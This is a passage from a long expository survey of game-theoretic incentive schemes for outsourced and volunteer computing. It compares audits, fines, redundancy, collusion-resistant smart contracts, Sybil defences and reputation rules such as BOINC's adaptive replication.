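Paying only the workers who gave the majority answer seems a natural way to reward accuracy, and it costs the master nothing to apply. Fernández Anta and colleagues compare this rule with paying everyone. In their model the master either audits, paying the workers who were right and fining the rest, or accepts the majority answer unchecked. They again assume the worst case, in which all cheats return the same wrong answer, and ask how often the master must audit so that the only equilibrium is for every worker to compute the task.

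If the master pays everyone, the threshold is the usual *c*/(*r* + *f*), or 0.1. If it pays only the majority, an honest worker in a group where all the others cheat is in the minority and gets paid only when the master audits. Its expected payoff falls to *pr* − *c*, while a cheat still expects *r* − *p*(*r* + *f*), so the condition becomes

*p* > (*r* + *c*) / (2*r* + *f*).

In the example this is 14/50, or 0.28, almost three times as high. Without a fine it is 0.7 instead of 0.4.

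When the master pays only the majority, a higher reward usually means more audits are needed. Doubling the reward to 20 raises the necessary audit rate to 0.34, whereas it lowers the rate to 0.08 when the master pays everyone. Under majority-only payment, the necessary rate rises with the reward whenever the fine is more than twice the cost of computing, because the honest worker in a cheating group gives up a larger payment by telling the truth. As the reward grows, the rate approaches one half.

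Majority payment has an advantage if most workers already compute, since a lone cheat loses its pay even when the master does not audit. But it punishes whoever differs from the group, so it strengthens the cheating equilibrium as well as the honest one. A master who is confident that its workers start out honest could reasonably use it. Fernández Anta and colleagues are not willing to rely on that, so they rule out majority payment for paid contractors. Paying everyone leads to the same wage bill with fewer audits.

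Punishing disagreement can also hurt honest workers. Wong describes a payment scheme that bans every member of a group whose answers are inconsistent. He points out that a determined saboteur could submit false results to get honest workers banned.

### One audited worker or several copies

Yurkewych, Levine and Rosenberg argued against redundancy in *On the Cost-Ineffectiveness of Redundancy in Commercial P2P Computing* (2005). As Fernández Anta and colleagues summarise it, they worked out how often a master must audit to keep workers honest when it uses one worker, several independent workers or several who collude. They concluded that hiring one worker is cost-effective, especially when workers may collude.

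Fernández Anta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a master that pays contractors, can choose how many to hire and wants only correct answers. If the master pays every worker, it has to audit at a rate above *c*/(*r* + *f*) however many it hires, because the others may all be cheating. Each extra worker therefore adds *r* to the cost and saves nothing. If an audit costs 5, one worker costs 10.50 per task and three cost 30.50.

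They also argue that voting can be the better choice if the master tolerates some errors, the number of workers is fixed and audits are expensive enough. Their proof does not support this, because it assumes that *L*, the loss from a wrong answer, is at least twice the cost of an audit. Under that assumption, the condition they derive can be met only if the reward is lower than the worker's cost of computing, in which case nobody would take the job.

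Khouzani and colleagues come out much more favourably for redundancy, because in their contracts the master duplicates only some tasks and the workers do not know which. Suppose it sends a share *d* of the tasks to two workers and the rest to one. Out of every 1 + *d* copies, 2*d* belong to duplicated tasks, so a worker holding a task has a partner with probability 2*d*/(1 + *d*). This has to be at least *c*/(*r* + *f*), which gives

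*d* = *c* / (2(*r* + *f*) − *c*).

With a reward of *r* = 4 and a fine of *f* = 30, the master needs to duplicate only one task in sixteen. A duplicated task puts two workers at risk of exposure, while an audit tests only one. The table compares the cost per task for the same values, and its rates are again thresholds.

| Arrangement | Audit costs 1 | Audit costs 5 | Audit costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
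| One worker, 11.8% of results audited | 4.12 | 4.59 | 8.71 |
| Second worker on one task in sixteen | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Two workers on every task | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

Occasional duplication is cheaper than auditing once an audit costs more than about 2.1, roughly half the worker's own cost of doing the task. If auditing means redoing the task, and the master's computers are no cheaper to run than the workers', duplication is always cheaper. Auditing is cheaper if an answer is quick to verify, such as a key a worker claims to have found. Pham and colleagues prove that a third copy never lowers the cost as long as workers do not communicate.

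The two groups disagree mainly about what happens when two cheats are given the same task. Fernández Anta and colleagues assume that the cheats' answers match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the cheating. Khouzani and colleagues assume that workers must also return evidence of the intermediate steps, so two guesses differ unless the workers coordinate. Fernández Anta and colleagues are right to be pessimistic when the lazy answer is obvious and the master asks only for the answer. If workers must also return a hash of the intermediate steps, Khouzani and colleagues' assumption is better.

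Even then, cheating remains a possible equilibrium under the contract that Khouzani and colleagues start from. When answers differ, the master fines both workers, so an honest worker paired with a cheat is fined too and gains nothing by computing. The researchers argue that workers would settle on the honest equilibrium because it pays them at least as well. A master that can recompute the occasional mismatch can fine only the worker who was wrong, and computing is then the best choice whatever the partner does.

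Redundancy helps most when the master can audit few or no results. In an earlier example, a master that could audit 5 percent of results and pay at most 10 per task needed to collect fines of at least 70. With duplication, a fine of 30 is enough without any audits. If the master can neither audit nor collect fines, it has to duplicate every task and pay 8. If it can't collect fines but can audit 40 percent of results, it does better to use a single worker and pay 10 only after a passed audit. This costs an average of 6 per task when an audit costs 5.

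A smart contract is an extreme case of a master that cannot audit. Many computers on the blockchain repeat every step it takes, so running a long computation there would be far too expensive. In *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation*, Küpçü and Safavi-Naini (2021) have the contract hire two workers and compare their answers to decide whether the result is correct. The comparison is slow on some blockchains, so *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* restricts its scheme to tasks that are not urgent.

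The savings from occasional duplication disappear if workers can find out which tasks have a second copy, because they would compute those and fake the rest. The master then has to audit the tasks it gave to only one worker or duplicate everything. Khouzani and colleagues show that with enough auditing capacity, a master should use a single audited worker unless an audit costs more than the sum of the worker's computing cost and the largest collectable fine, which is 34 in the example. In that case, duplicating everything keeps workers honest only if the two who share a task don't collude on an answer.

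## What if workers collude, or one person runs many accounts?

Comparing two workers' answers to the same task doesn't expose cheating if both return the same bogus answer. Workers can collude by secretly agreeing on that answer in advance, and the master then pays both of them for nothing. One person can do the same by opening many accounts and posing as many workers, which is called a Sybil attack. People who have never met can also collude by running the same altered client, if it computes its bogus answer from the task's data and so returns the same one to everybody.

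### How many accounts it takes

Suppose the master sends each of *N* tasks to two workers chosen at random, and an attacker controls a share *a* of the workers. The attacker receives the first copy of about *aN* tasks, and has a chance *a* of also receiving the second copy of each. They can therefore expect to hold both copies of *a*²*N* tasks. Szajda, Lawson and Owen point out in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations* that this equals one task when *a* is 1/√*N*. For a million tasks, that is 0.1 percent of the workers.

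At SETI@home's peak of about a million participants, 0.1 percent was 1,000 accounts. Szajda and his co-authors note that a determined person can obtain hundreds of user names, and that SETI@home gained more than 5,000 new ones on some days, so a batch of false accounts might not have stood out. Waiting for the first copy of a task to come back before sending out the second doesn't help the master, because colluding accounts can still expect to receive both copies of the same number of tasks, and the job takes twice as long.

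If a million tasks are each sent to two workers, an attacker with 0.1 percent of the workers does 2,000 copies and can safely fake about one task, because they hold both copies of it. That is enough for a saboteur who wants a wrong answer in the data, but it saves a rational worker almost no computing. An attacker with a tenth of the workers would receive 190,000 different tasks and hold both copies of 10,000 of them, so faking those 10,000 would save about 5 percent of their computing. These figures apply only if the master assigns copies at random. If it sends the two copies of a task one right after the other, somebody who requests work from many accounts at once will get both much more often.

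### Hiding the number of copies

A worker who holds two copies of a task can cheat safely only if no third copy exists. Golle and Stubblebine therefore proposed varying the number of copies at random. In one version, the master tosses a coin after sending each copy and sends another if it lands heads. Half the tasks then go out once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times and so on. This uses two copies per task on average, the same as sending every task twice.

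With a million tasks, only 500,000 of the two million copies belong to tasks that were sent out once. An attacker who fakes a task after receiving one copy therefore runs a 75 percent risk that another worker also has it. With two copies, the risk is 87.5 percent. For *k* copies, the risk is 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵏ⁺¹, where *x* is the probability of sending another copy.

Szajda and colleagues noticed that this protection is uneven. A sensible attacker would fake only the tasks of which they hold a single copy, so the extra risk on the others is wasted. Their own scheme, the Balanced distribution, makes the risk the same however many copies the attacker holds. If the master wants that risk to be α, the number of tasks with *i* copies is

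*N* × (1 − α)/α × (ln(1/(1 − α)))ⁱ / *i*!

and the average number of copies per task is ln(1/(1 − α))/α. The table compares the two schemes for a million tasks and a risk of 75 percent.

| Copies of a task | Tasks, coin-toss scheme | Tasks, Balanced distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 462,098 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 320,302 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 148,010 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 51,296 |
| 5 or more | 62,500 | 18,294 |
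| Total copies | 2.00 million | 1.85 million |

Someone who holds every copy of the most-copied tasks could still cheat safely. The master can deal with this by computing two tasks itself and sending out one more copy of each than of any of the remaining tasks.

An attacker's risk of being caught falls as their share of the workers grows, because they hold more of the other copies of each task. Under the Balanced distribution, with a target risk of α and an attacker who controls a share a of the workers, the risk is 1 − (1 − α)¹⁻ᵃ. If α is 75 percent, the risk is 71 percent for an attacker with a tenth of the workers and 50 percent for one with half. Some schemes need slightly fewer copies but protect much less against large attackers. For a target of 50 percent and 100,000 tasks, one such scheme uses 1.35 copies per task, compared with 1.39 for the Balanced distribution. An attacker with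 a fifth of the workers could fake some tasks at a risk of 0.2 percent under that scheme, compared with 43 percent under the Balanced distribution.

A master that worries only about rational workers can aim for a much lower chance of catching a cheat. With *r* = 4, *c* = 4 and *f* = 30, that chance has to exceed *c*/(*r* + *f*), or 11.8 percent, and the Balanced distribution achieves this with 6.4 percent more copies than tasks. If workers don't communicate, the arrangement with the fewest copies sends one task in sixteen to a second worker, which adds 6.25 percent. With only slightly more copies, the Balanced distribution also deters a worker who happens to hold two copies of a task. The master must recompute a task whenever the answers differ, because a majority vote would accept a wrong answer from an attacker who holds two copies out of three.

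### Groups that compute once or cheat together

Audits work against colluders because they don't rely on comparing workers' answers. In the model of Fernández Anta and colleagues, workers belong to secret groups, and each group makes one decision. Either one member computes the task and everyone returns that member's answer, or nobody computes it and everyone returns the same bogus answer. A group can be several people or one person with several accounts, so the model covers Sybil attacks. The master doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it pays and fines each account separately.

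If the master pays every worker it does not catch, a group of *m* workers earns *mr* − *c* by computing and expects *m*(*r* − *p*(*r* + *f*)) from cheating. Honesty is better when

*p* > *c* / (*m*(*r* + *f*)).

With *r* = 10, *c* = 4 and *f* = 30, the audit rate needed to deter cheating is 3.3 percent for a group of three, compared with 10 percent for a lone worker. The group saves one computation by cheating, as a lone worker does, but if audited it loses three rewards and pays three fines.

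The master therefore has to set the audit rate high enough to deter the smallest group. If it lowered the rate to 3.3 percent because most of its workers were in groups of three, a lone worker would expect 8.7 from cheating and 6 from honest work. At 10 percent, a group of three expects 18 from cheating and 26 from honest work. Colluders who work honestly don't make the results less accurate, since they only avoid repeating the same computation.

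Paying only the majority makes collusion a bigger problem. The required rate is then (*mr* + *c*)/(*m*(2*r* + *f*)), which is 28 percent for a lone worker and 23 percent for a group of three. It never falls below 20 percent, however large the group.

These rates depend on collecting a fine from every account. If one person owns three accounts but has only 30 to lose in total, the threshold is 4/60, or 6.7 percent, still below the lone worker's. If the accounts have no deposits, the threshold rises to 4/30, or 13.3 percent, and a master that audits 10 percent of tasks will not deter them. Requiring a deposit for each open task solves this, because a hundred accounts must then deposit as much as one account doing the same work.

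The model also assumes that nobody gains from the wrong answer itself. If an outsider offered 100 to the group of three for getting a false result accepted, the master would have to audit 47 percent of tasks.

Khouzani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about redundancy. They look for the cheapest contract that makes honest work at least as profitable as collusion when two workers can recognise a shared task and agree on an answer. If the master can deter cheating only with audits, this contract never sends a task to both workers. Two colluders behave like one worker, so the master could drop one, audit just as many results and save a reward. Redundancy helps only if the master can turn the colluders against each other, for example with a bounty.

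### Three contracts that reward betrayal

In the smart contracts of *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, each of the two cloud providers puts up a deposit, which serves as the fine *f*. If their answers match, the master pays both and returns the deposits. If the answers differ, the trusted third party recomputes the task for a fee. A provider that cheated loses its deposit. If the other provider was honest, it receives what remains of that deposit after the fee.

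Suppose the fee is 25, with *r* = 10, *c* = 4 and *f* = 30 as before. An honest provider whose partner cheats earns 10 − 4 + (30 − 25) = 11. The table gives both payoffs under this arrangement, called the Prisoner's contract.

| | Provider 2 computes | Provider 2 sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider 1 computes** | 6, 6 | 11, −30 |
| **Provider 1 sends the agreed wrong answer** | −30, 11 | 10, 10 |

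The two would earn more by cheating together than by computing, but the leftover deposit works like a bounty, so the only equilibrium is for both to compute. The deposit must exceed the cost of computing plus the fee, which total 29 here. With a deposit of 28, an honest provider would earn only 9 when its partner cheated, and cheating together would also be an equilibrium.

The Prisoner's contract works because neither provider can trust the other's promise to cheat. But the providers can make that promise binding with a smart contract of their own. In the Colluder's contract, the ringleader, who proposes the collusion, pays the other provider a bribe smaller than *c*. Each provider also puts up a second deposit, which it forfeits to the other if it doesn't send the agreed wrong answer. With a bribe of 1, the second deposit has to be more than 40. With a deposit of 45, the payoffs are as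 follows.

| | Follower computes | Follower sends the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Ringleader computes** | 6, 6 | −35, 16 |
| **Ringleader sends the agreed wrong answer** | 15, −34 | 9, 11 |

Each provider now does better by sending the wrong answer, whatever the other does, so both cheat and the master accepts a bogus result.

The master's remedy is the Traitor's contract, which it offers to the first provider that reports the collusion. The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract, reports the collusion to the master, and only then signs the Colluder's contract too. It submits the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its second deposit and the bribe, and gives the master the correct answer separately. The master then calls in the third party, which finds that both providers cheated. The master takes both original deposits and pays the follower 45, which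 is its original deposit of 30, the reward of 10 and a bonus of 5.

The traitor ends up with 12 after the cost of computing and the bribe, compared with 11 for keeping quiet. The ringleader loses 31. The master collects 60 in deposits and pays out 70, so it gets the correct answer for 10, half the usual price. A provider that falsely reports collusion forfeits 25, enough to cover the third party's fee.

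A rational ringleader can foresee the betrayal, so it never proposes the collusion. In the only equilibrium of the whole game, both providers compute and earn 6 each, and nobody calls the third party.

The colluders could respond with another contract between themselves. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* argues that they cannot, because once the third party steps in, a provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. That is true of the payments under the Prisoner's contract, but not of payments the colluders arrange with each other. They could agree to destroy both second deposits if the third party is called in after they have sent matching answers. A traitor would then end up with −33 instead of 12, so neither would report the other. The master could raise the bonus, but the colluders could raise their deposits to match. The master would do better to call in the third party occasionally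 at random, which amounts to auditing.

The contracts cost little to run. On the Ethereum blockchain in 2017, transaction fees were $0.65 for the Prisoner's contract, or $0.88 with a dispute, and $0.53 for the Traitor's contract. These figures change with the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, which was then about $87.

The second provider costs much more. According to Amazon's own calculator, moving to its cloud would have saved companies between 50 and 69 percent of the cost of running their own machines, so paying for two clouds would have cost between 61 and 99 percent as much as running their own. The providers also have to lock up a lot of money. The third party's fee must exceed both rewards together, or the master would hire the third party instead, so the deposit on each job has to be more than twice the reward.

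### A referee that checks one small step

The master can do without the trusted third party if it can settle disputes itself with little work. In the scheme from *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019), each of two workers returns the answer, the number of steps it took and the root of a Merkle tree over the whole record of the computation. If the reports match, the master pays both a modest reward. If they differ, it questions both workers about their trees and uses their answers to decide whether each has won or lost. A winner receives a much larger reward, and a loser receives nothing.

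The referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the computation's length and memory use, so doubling a task's length adds very little to it. A worker who agrees to collude can betray its partner by computing the task and collecting the large reward, and neither worker needs a deposit. In equilibrium the workers are honest, and the master only has to check that the two reports are equal. Building the tree multiplies each worker's computation by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the memory used, and the master has to pay for the extra work.

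The mechanism still works if the workers talk to each other, but it fails if they can make binding agreements, for example to share the payments afterwards. The Colluder's contract is such an agreement, so anyone with access to a blockchain can get around the assumption that workers can't make them.

### One owner, two accounts

All these schemes rely on one colluder gaining at the other's expense, but if one person owns both accounts, that person takes both the gain and the loss. Under the Prisoner's contract, an owner of both providers earns 16 by computing the task once and sending the answer from both accounts, and 20 by sending the same bogus answer from both. Betraying one account with the other would give 11 − 30 = −19, and so would using the Traitor's contract. The owner therefore cheats, and can do so without a contract. Because the two answers match, the master has no disagreement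 that would prompt a call to the third party.

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* treats each cloud as a separate adversary, so its security analysis does not cover this case. That assumption is reasonable for two large competing companies with known owners, but not for anonymous accounts on a volunteer project or in a marketplace for idle PCs.

One person who owns both accounts can also exploit the referee scheme. Suppose matching reports earn 10 each and the winner of a dispute gets 100. The owner could compute the task on one account, lie on the other and collect 100, which leaves 96 after the computing cost of 4. The master would get the right answer but pay five times the normal price of 20. The master can avoid staged disputes by never paying the winner more than it takes from the loser, as under the Prisoner's contract, but it would then need deposits again.

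Random audits still work, because one person with two accounts is equivalent to two colluding workers. If the master calls in the third party on 5 percent of matching answers, a cheating owner expects 20 − 0.05 × 80 = 16, the same as from honest work, so a slightly higher rate deters cheating. If the third party charges 25 per audit, the two providers and the audits cost the master 21.25 per task. A single provider, which has no one to collude with, costs 12.50 per task when the master audits it 10 percent of the time.

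### Finding colluders in the voting record

A master that keeps using redundancy can look for colluders in its records. Staab (2010) observes in *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources* that two honest workers on the same task nearly always end up on the same side of the vote, whether they win or lose, while a colluder and an honest worker often end up on opposite sides. For each pair of workers, the master counts the tasks they shared, *n*, and the tasks on which they were on the same side, *y*. It scores their similarity as (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a pair that agreed on nine tasks out of ten scores 0.83. A clustering program then sorts the workers into groups with high scores. The master takes the largest group to be the honest workers and suspects everyone else.

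Staab simulated 100 workers, ten of them colluders, with three workers on each task. When the colluders cheated at every opportunity, the method identified all of them without a false accusation once each pair of workers had shared about four tasks on average. Colluders who cheated only when they knew they had a majority were much harder to find, because they had one on fewer than 3 percent of tasks and behaved honestly on the rest. One clustering program needed about 60 shared tasks per pair to find them almost perfectly, and another had found none after 200.

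Workers must complete many tasks to accumulate those meetings. Each task brings a worker together with two others, so in a pool of 100, a worker needs about 200 tasks to meet every other worker four times and about 3,000 to meet them all 60 times. An ordinary PC completed two or three workunits a day for SETI@home. At that rate, 200 tasks would have taken about eighty days, and 3,000 more than three years. If a project with a million workers assigned tasks at random, each worker would need to do two million tasks to meet every other worker four times. The master would have to keep its workers in small pools to use the method. Anyone who left and came back under a new name would start with a clean record.

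Colluders can go undetected for years if they cheat only when they hold every copy of a task, because no honest worker ever disagrees with them. If ten of a hundred workers collude and each task has three copies, they would hold all three for fewer than one task in a thousand. Staab points out that colluders must know how many copies exist to do this, so the master can counter them by varying the number, as Golle and Stubblebine proposed for other reasons.

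The method also assumes that colluders make up less than half of the workers. Staab says this might not hold because of the Sybil attack, in which one person runs many accounts. If those accounts outnumber the honest workers in a pool, they form the largest group, and the master suspects the honest workers instead.

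## Can a worker's track record replace checking?

A worker who does many tasks for the same master builds up a record. The master can threaten to close the account of any worker it catches cheating, which puts all of that worker's future pay at risk. It can also check workers with good records less often. Together these measures may let the master check only about one task in a hundred, provided that workers can't easily replace a bad record with a new account.

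### A closed account as a fine

Suppose the master collects no fines but closes a worker's account the first time an audit exposes a bogus result. The worker expects to do *T* more tasks after the current one, and earns *r* − *c* on each if it works honestly. Losing the account therefore costs it *T*(*r* − *c*), which takes the place of the fine in the usual threshold:

*p* > *c* / (*r* + *T*(*r* − *c*)).

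The formula assumes that the worker is equally likely to leave after any task, so *T* stays the same over time.

With *r* = 10 and *c* = 4, each future task is worth 6. A worker who expects five more tasks has 30 to lose, so the master needs to audit 10 percent of results, as it would with a fine of 30. If the worker expects 100 more tasks, auditing 0.7 percent is enough.

The threat of closing a worker's account works only if the master pays more than the work costs. A worker who receives 4 for a task that costs 4 loses no future profit when its account closes. If the worker expects 100 more tasks and an audit costs 5, the master's cheapest option is to pay about 4.40 and audit 9 percent of results, for a total of 4.85 per task. That is close to the 4.59 the master would spend with a collectable fine of 30.

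The threat of losing future pay doesn't deter a worker on its last task, so the master would have to audit 40 percent of results to prevent cheating there. At an audit rate of 10 percent, a worker who knows when it will stop does best to compute every task until four remain and then fake those. A worker who planned to do only four tasks would fake them all. The master can prevent this by always holding back the pay for the three most recent tasks as a deposit of 30.

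### Starting again under a new name

Closing a cheating worker's account punishes the worker only as much as it costs to replace the account. If the worker can register again at once and earn the same 10 per task under a new name, it loses only the reward for the task the master audited. The master must then audit 40 percent of results, however long the worker plans to stay.

Making new accounts less profitable restores the threat. Suppose the master pays nothing for a new account's first three tasks. A worker who has to start again gives up 10 on each, so being caught costs it 30. The master has to check all three tasks, since otherwise newcomers would fake them. Honest newcomers also have to spend 12 on computing before they earn anything, which, like a deposit, will discourage some from joining.

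In a doctoral thesis on volunteer computing, Domingues proposes admitting people by invitation and linking the invitations to credit, to attract more trustworthy participants. This would make new accounts harder to get without charging newcomers, but a project that relies on open sign-up would probably grow more slowly.

### Scoring how likely a result is to be right

The master can also use a worker's record to decide how many copies of a task to send out. In *Volunteer Computing*, his MIT doctoral thesis, Sarmenta (2001) objected that voting requires at least two copies of every task, even if workers are nearly always right. He proposed that the master instead estimate the probability that each result is correct, which he called its credibility. The master sends out more copies of a task until one answer's credibility reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 99.9 percent and the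 estimates are sound, at most one accepted answer in a thousand is wrong.

The estimates start from spot checks. The master assumes an upper limit *g* on the share of saboteurs, say 20 percent, so a newcomer's result has a credibility of 80 percent. By the reasoning behind Sarmenta's bound for spot checks with a blacklist, the chance that a worker who has passed *k* checks returns a wrong result is less than

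*g* / (1 − *g*) × 1 / (*ke*).

After a worker passes ten checks, the estimated chance that one of its results is wrong is 0.92 percent, so its results have a credibility of about 99.1 percent. After 92 passed checks, that chance falls below 0.1 percent, and the master can accept a single copy of a result.

For less experienced workers, the master combines the scores of everyone who returned an answer. Suppose a worker with ten passes returns answer A and a newcomer returns answer B. There are three possibilities:

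- A is right and B is wrong, with probability 0.991 × 0.2 = 0.198.
- B is right and A is wrong, with probability 0.009 × 0.8 = 0.007.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.009 × 0.2 = 0.002.

The two answers cannot both be right, so the credibility of A is 0.198 divided by the sum of the three probabilities, or 95.6 percent. That is below the threshold, so the master sends out a third copy. If another worker with ten passes also returns A, its credibility rises to 99.96 percent and the master accepts it. An ordinary majority vote would give the newcomer's answer as much weight as the others.

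In Sarmenta's simulations, this method produced error rates several orders of magnitude lower than voting did for the same slowdown. He also suggests using credibility in searches for a single key. If workers have reported on every block and none has reported finding the key, the master can hand out the blocks again, starting with those searched by the least credible workers. When a fifth of the workers are bad, the master needs to go through the blocks only 1.25 times as often on average.

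The scores depend on Sarmenta's assumption that each saboteur gives wrong answers at random and at a constant rate. A worker who computes honestly until the master has checked them 92 times, and then returns only wrong answers, still has a credibility of 99.9 percent. Votes also count for too much if workers collude, because multiplying their chances of error assumes that they err independently.

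### BOINC's adaptive replication

BOINC lets projects reduce duplicate computing in a similar way, through what it calls adaptive replication. According to *Job replication* in its documentation, the server decides at random whether to send out more copies of a job, with odds that depend on the error rate of the computer that received the first. If that rate is low, the server usually sends no more. A contributor to *Quorum of one*, a discussion on the Einstein@home site, believed that most projects now use adaptive replication.

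The rule counts how many of a computer's results in a row have matched another computer's. While the count is below ten, the server duplicates all of that computer's jobs. From ten onwards, it duplicates each job with probability one divided by the count, so a computer with a count of 100 has 1 percent of its jobs duplicated. A wrong result resets the count to zero. In *Minimum Quorum / Replication Question* (2021), a World Community Grid volunteer recalled a similar rule, under which a machine needed 10 or 15 good results before most of its work went unchecked.

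The count rises only when a second computer confirms a result, so it grows more and more slowly. A computer that does 10,000 jobs without an error has about 140 of them duplicated. Duplicating those jobs adds 1.4 percent to the computing, compared with 100 percent for duplicating every job.

BOINC's previous rule, which a volunteer quoted on GPUGRID's forum in *Scheduling configurations updated* (2009), used an estimate of each computer's recent error rate. According to the formulas in *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018), the estimate began at 10 percent. Each good result multiplied it by 0.95, and each bad one added 10 percentage points. The server duplicated every job until the estimate fell to 5 percent, which took 14 good results. After 100 good results, the server still duplicated about 11 percent of jobs, so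 the current rule saves much more computing on reliable machines.

But the current rule gives a rational worker a simple way to cheat. It can compute ten jobs to earn the server's trust, fake every job until the server duplicates one, and then start again. The server duplicates one job in ten, so on average nine fakes get through before the worker is caught. With a reward of 10 and a computing cost of 4, the worker earns an average of 7.5 per job, compared with 6 for honest work. Nearly half of the results the project accepts from it are bogus.

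This works because a worker who loses the server's trust loses no pay, while the project has to duplicate the next ten jobs. A volunteer project may be able to accept that, but a company that pays contractors would need to add a penalty. Closing the account works if the worker expects to stay long enough. At a count of 100, with 1 percent of jobs duplicated, the worker must expect at least 65 more jobs for honesty to be its best choice.

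### Workers who learn from their pay

All these calculations assume that workers know the audit rate and the fine. *Applying the dynamics of evolution to achieve reliability in master–worker computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2013) instead models workers who know only what they did and what they earned. The master sends each task to the same group of workers and, unless it audits, pays only those who gave the majority answer.

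Each worker has a probability of cheating, which it adjusts after every round. It becomes more likely to repeat what it just did if its profit exceeded its aspiration, the minimum it expects to earn, and less likely if its profit fell short. In the simulations, the reward was 1, the computing cost and the aspiration were both 0.1, and there was usually no fine. Workers changed their probability by a tenth of the difference between profit and aspiration. An honest worker who gets paid makes a profit of 0.9, so its probability of cheating falls by 8 percentage points. A cheat who gets paid becomes 9 points more likely to cheat again, while one who gets nothing becomes 1 point less likely.

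The master also learns from each audit, raising its audit rate if more than half of the workers cheated and lowering it if fewer did. If all nine workers are honest, the rate falls by 5 percentage points, but it never goes below 1 percent.

Christoforou and colleagues analyse this as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The state consists of the audit rate and every worker's probability of cheating. They look for closed sets, groups of states that the process can never leave. The master reaches "eventual correctness" when the process enters a closed set in which most workers always compute. From then on, every answer the master accepts is correct.

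They prove that, if the workers don't adjust too abruptly, the master can reach this state exactly when it pays more than half of the workers enough to cover both their computing cost and their aspiration. It must also keep auditing at some minimum rate. If the audit rate fell to zero while most workers were cheating, the master would keep rewarding them forever for being in the majority.

The general bound on how long this takes is far too loose to be useful. With the simulation's values it comes to 10²⁰² rounds, but simulated workers who started out cheating half the time stopped within about 100. Fines made them stop sooner. When every worker started out cheating, a master that audited every round at first reached its minimum audit rate in 25 percent less time than one that started with a 50 percent audit rate.

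The result depends on workers never experimenting. Once a worker's probability of cheating reaches zero, it computes every task and never learns that the master now audits only one round in a hundred. If five out of nine workers realized this, they could agree to return the same bogus answer and each earn 0.99 per round instead of 0.9. Christoforou and colleagues had tested the mechanism only on simulated workers and were still designing experiments with real ones.

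### Four reputation formulas

The 2018 paper adds workers who always cheat and workers who never do. When the master doesn't audit, it weights each worker's vote by that worker's reputation. Christoforou and colleagues compare four formulas for reputation, in which *A* is the number of times the master has audited the worker, *V* is the number of audits the worker has passed and *S* is the number passed since the worker's last failure. *E* is the estimated error rate from BOINC's older rule. The last three columns show the reputation of a worker who passes 20 audits, fails one and then passes ten more.

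| Reputation | Formula | After 20 passes | After the failure | After 10 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (*V* + 1)/(*A* + 2) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Exponential | 0.5 to the power *A* − *V* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older BOINC | 1 − √(*E*/0.05), or 0 if *E* > 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| BOINC | 1 − 1/*S*, or 0 if *S* < 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9 |

A failure barely lowers the linear score of a worker with a long good record. The exponential score halves with each failure and never recovers, so a worker who has failed twice would do better to open a new account, whose score starts at 0.5.

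Christoforou and colleagues prove that one worker who isn't malicious is enough for eventual correctness, if the master covers the cost and aspiration of every rational worker and the formula for scoring workers has two properties. First, if the master audits in consecutive rounds, workers who pass must overtake those who fail within a limited number of audits. Second, if one group has a higher total score than another and everyone passes the next audit, the higher-scoring group must stay ahead. Only the exponential formula has both properties.

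BOINC's formula lacks the second property. Suppose one worker has passed 20 audits in a row, for a score of 0.95, and four others have passed nine each, for a score of zero. If all five pass the next audit, the four jump to 0.9 each and can outvote the first worker by almost four to one. If the four sometimes cheat, the master may now accept their wrong answers, even though it was right to trust the first worker before the audit. Under the exponential formula, which side has more weight can change only when somebody fails an audit.

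This made a difference in the simulations, which used nine workers and the same payments as before. When the master paid only one worker enough to cover its cost and aspiration, only the exponential formula led to lasting correctness within 2,000 rounds. When it paid everyone enough, all four formulas did. The system settled after about 100 rounds if workers cheated half the time at first. If they always cheated at first, it took 120 to 150 rounds with three of the formulas and about 200 with the older BOINC one.

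Reputation scores helped most when malicious workers were in the majority. Without them, the master had to audit every round, but with them it could lower its audit rate to 1 percent even when eight of the nine workers were malicious. When all nine workers were rational, a master without reputation scores did as well or slightly better, because the payments alone made the workers honest.

In another test, five of nine honest workers became malicious at round 500. All four formulas restored correct results, but only after a few hundred rounds. The delay is hard to avoid, because a master that audits 1 percent of rounds waits 100 rounds on average for its next audit and learns nothing about its workers in the meantime. The linear formula recovered fastest, but the master had to audit much more often. The exponential formula took longer because the scores of the workers who stayed honest could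 not rise.

The mechanism is also expensive when all workers are rational, because the master pays nine of them for each task. With a reward of 1, a computing cost of 0.1 and no fine, the master could keep a single worker honest by auditing 10 percent of results. Using nine workers and auditing 1 percent of results is cheaper only if an audit costs more than about 89, almost 900 times the cost of a worker's computation.

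### Choosing the workers with the best records

Most projects have far more workers than they need for any one task. In Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), *Internet Computing*, the master sends each task to the workers with the highest reputations in a larger pool. A worker's reputation is its score for correct answers multiplied by the share of tasks it has replied to, with one added to both counts in that share. Replies are included because volunteers switch their computers off. Christoforou and colleagues cite a finding by Heien and others that half of BOINC's computers were available less than 40 percent of the time.

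They prove that, with BOINC's formula, the master may never reach lasting correctness if one honest worker is always available and all the others are honest but only sometimes available. The master would reach it if the others were malicious. A worker's score stays at zero until it has passed ten audits, so the first five workers to get there receive every later task. If the reliable worker is not among them and each of the five is available half the time, nobody replies in one round out of 32 on average. Malicious workers never pass an audit, so they cannot keep the reliable worker out.

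The problem did not arise in 100 simulated runs for each setting, because the reliable worker always got into the chosen group. It would also be easy to fix, since a real project can send a task to someone else if nobody replies.

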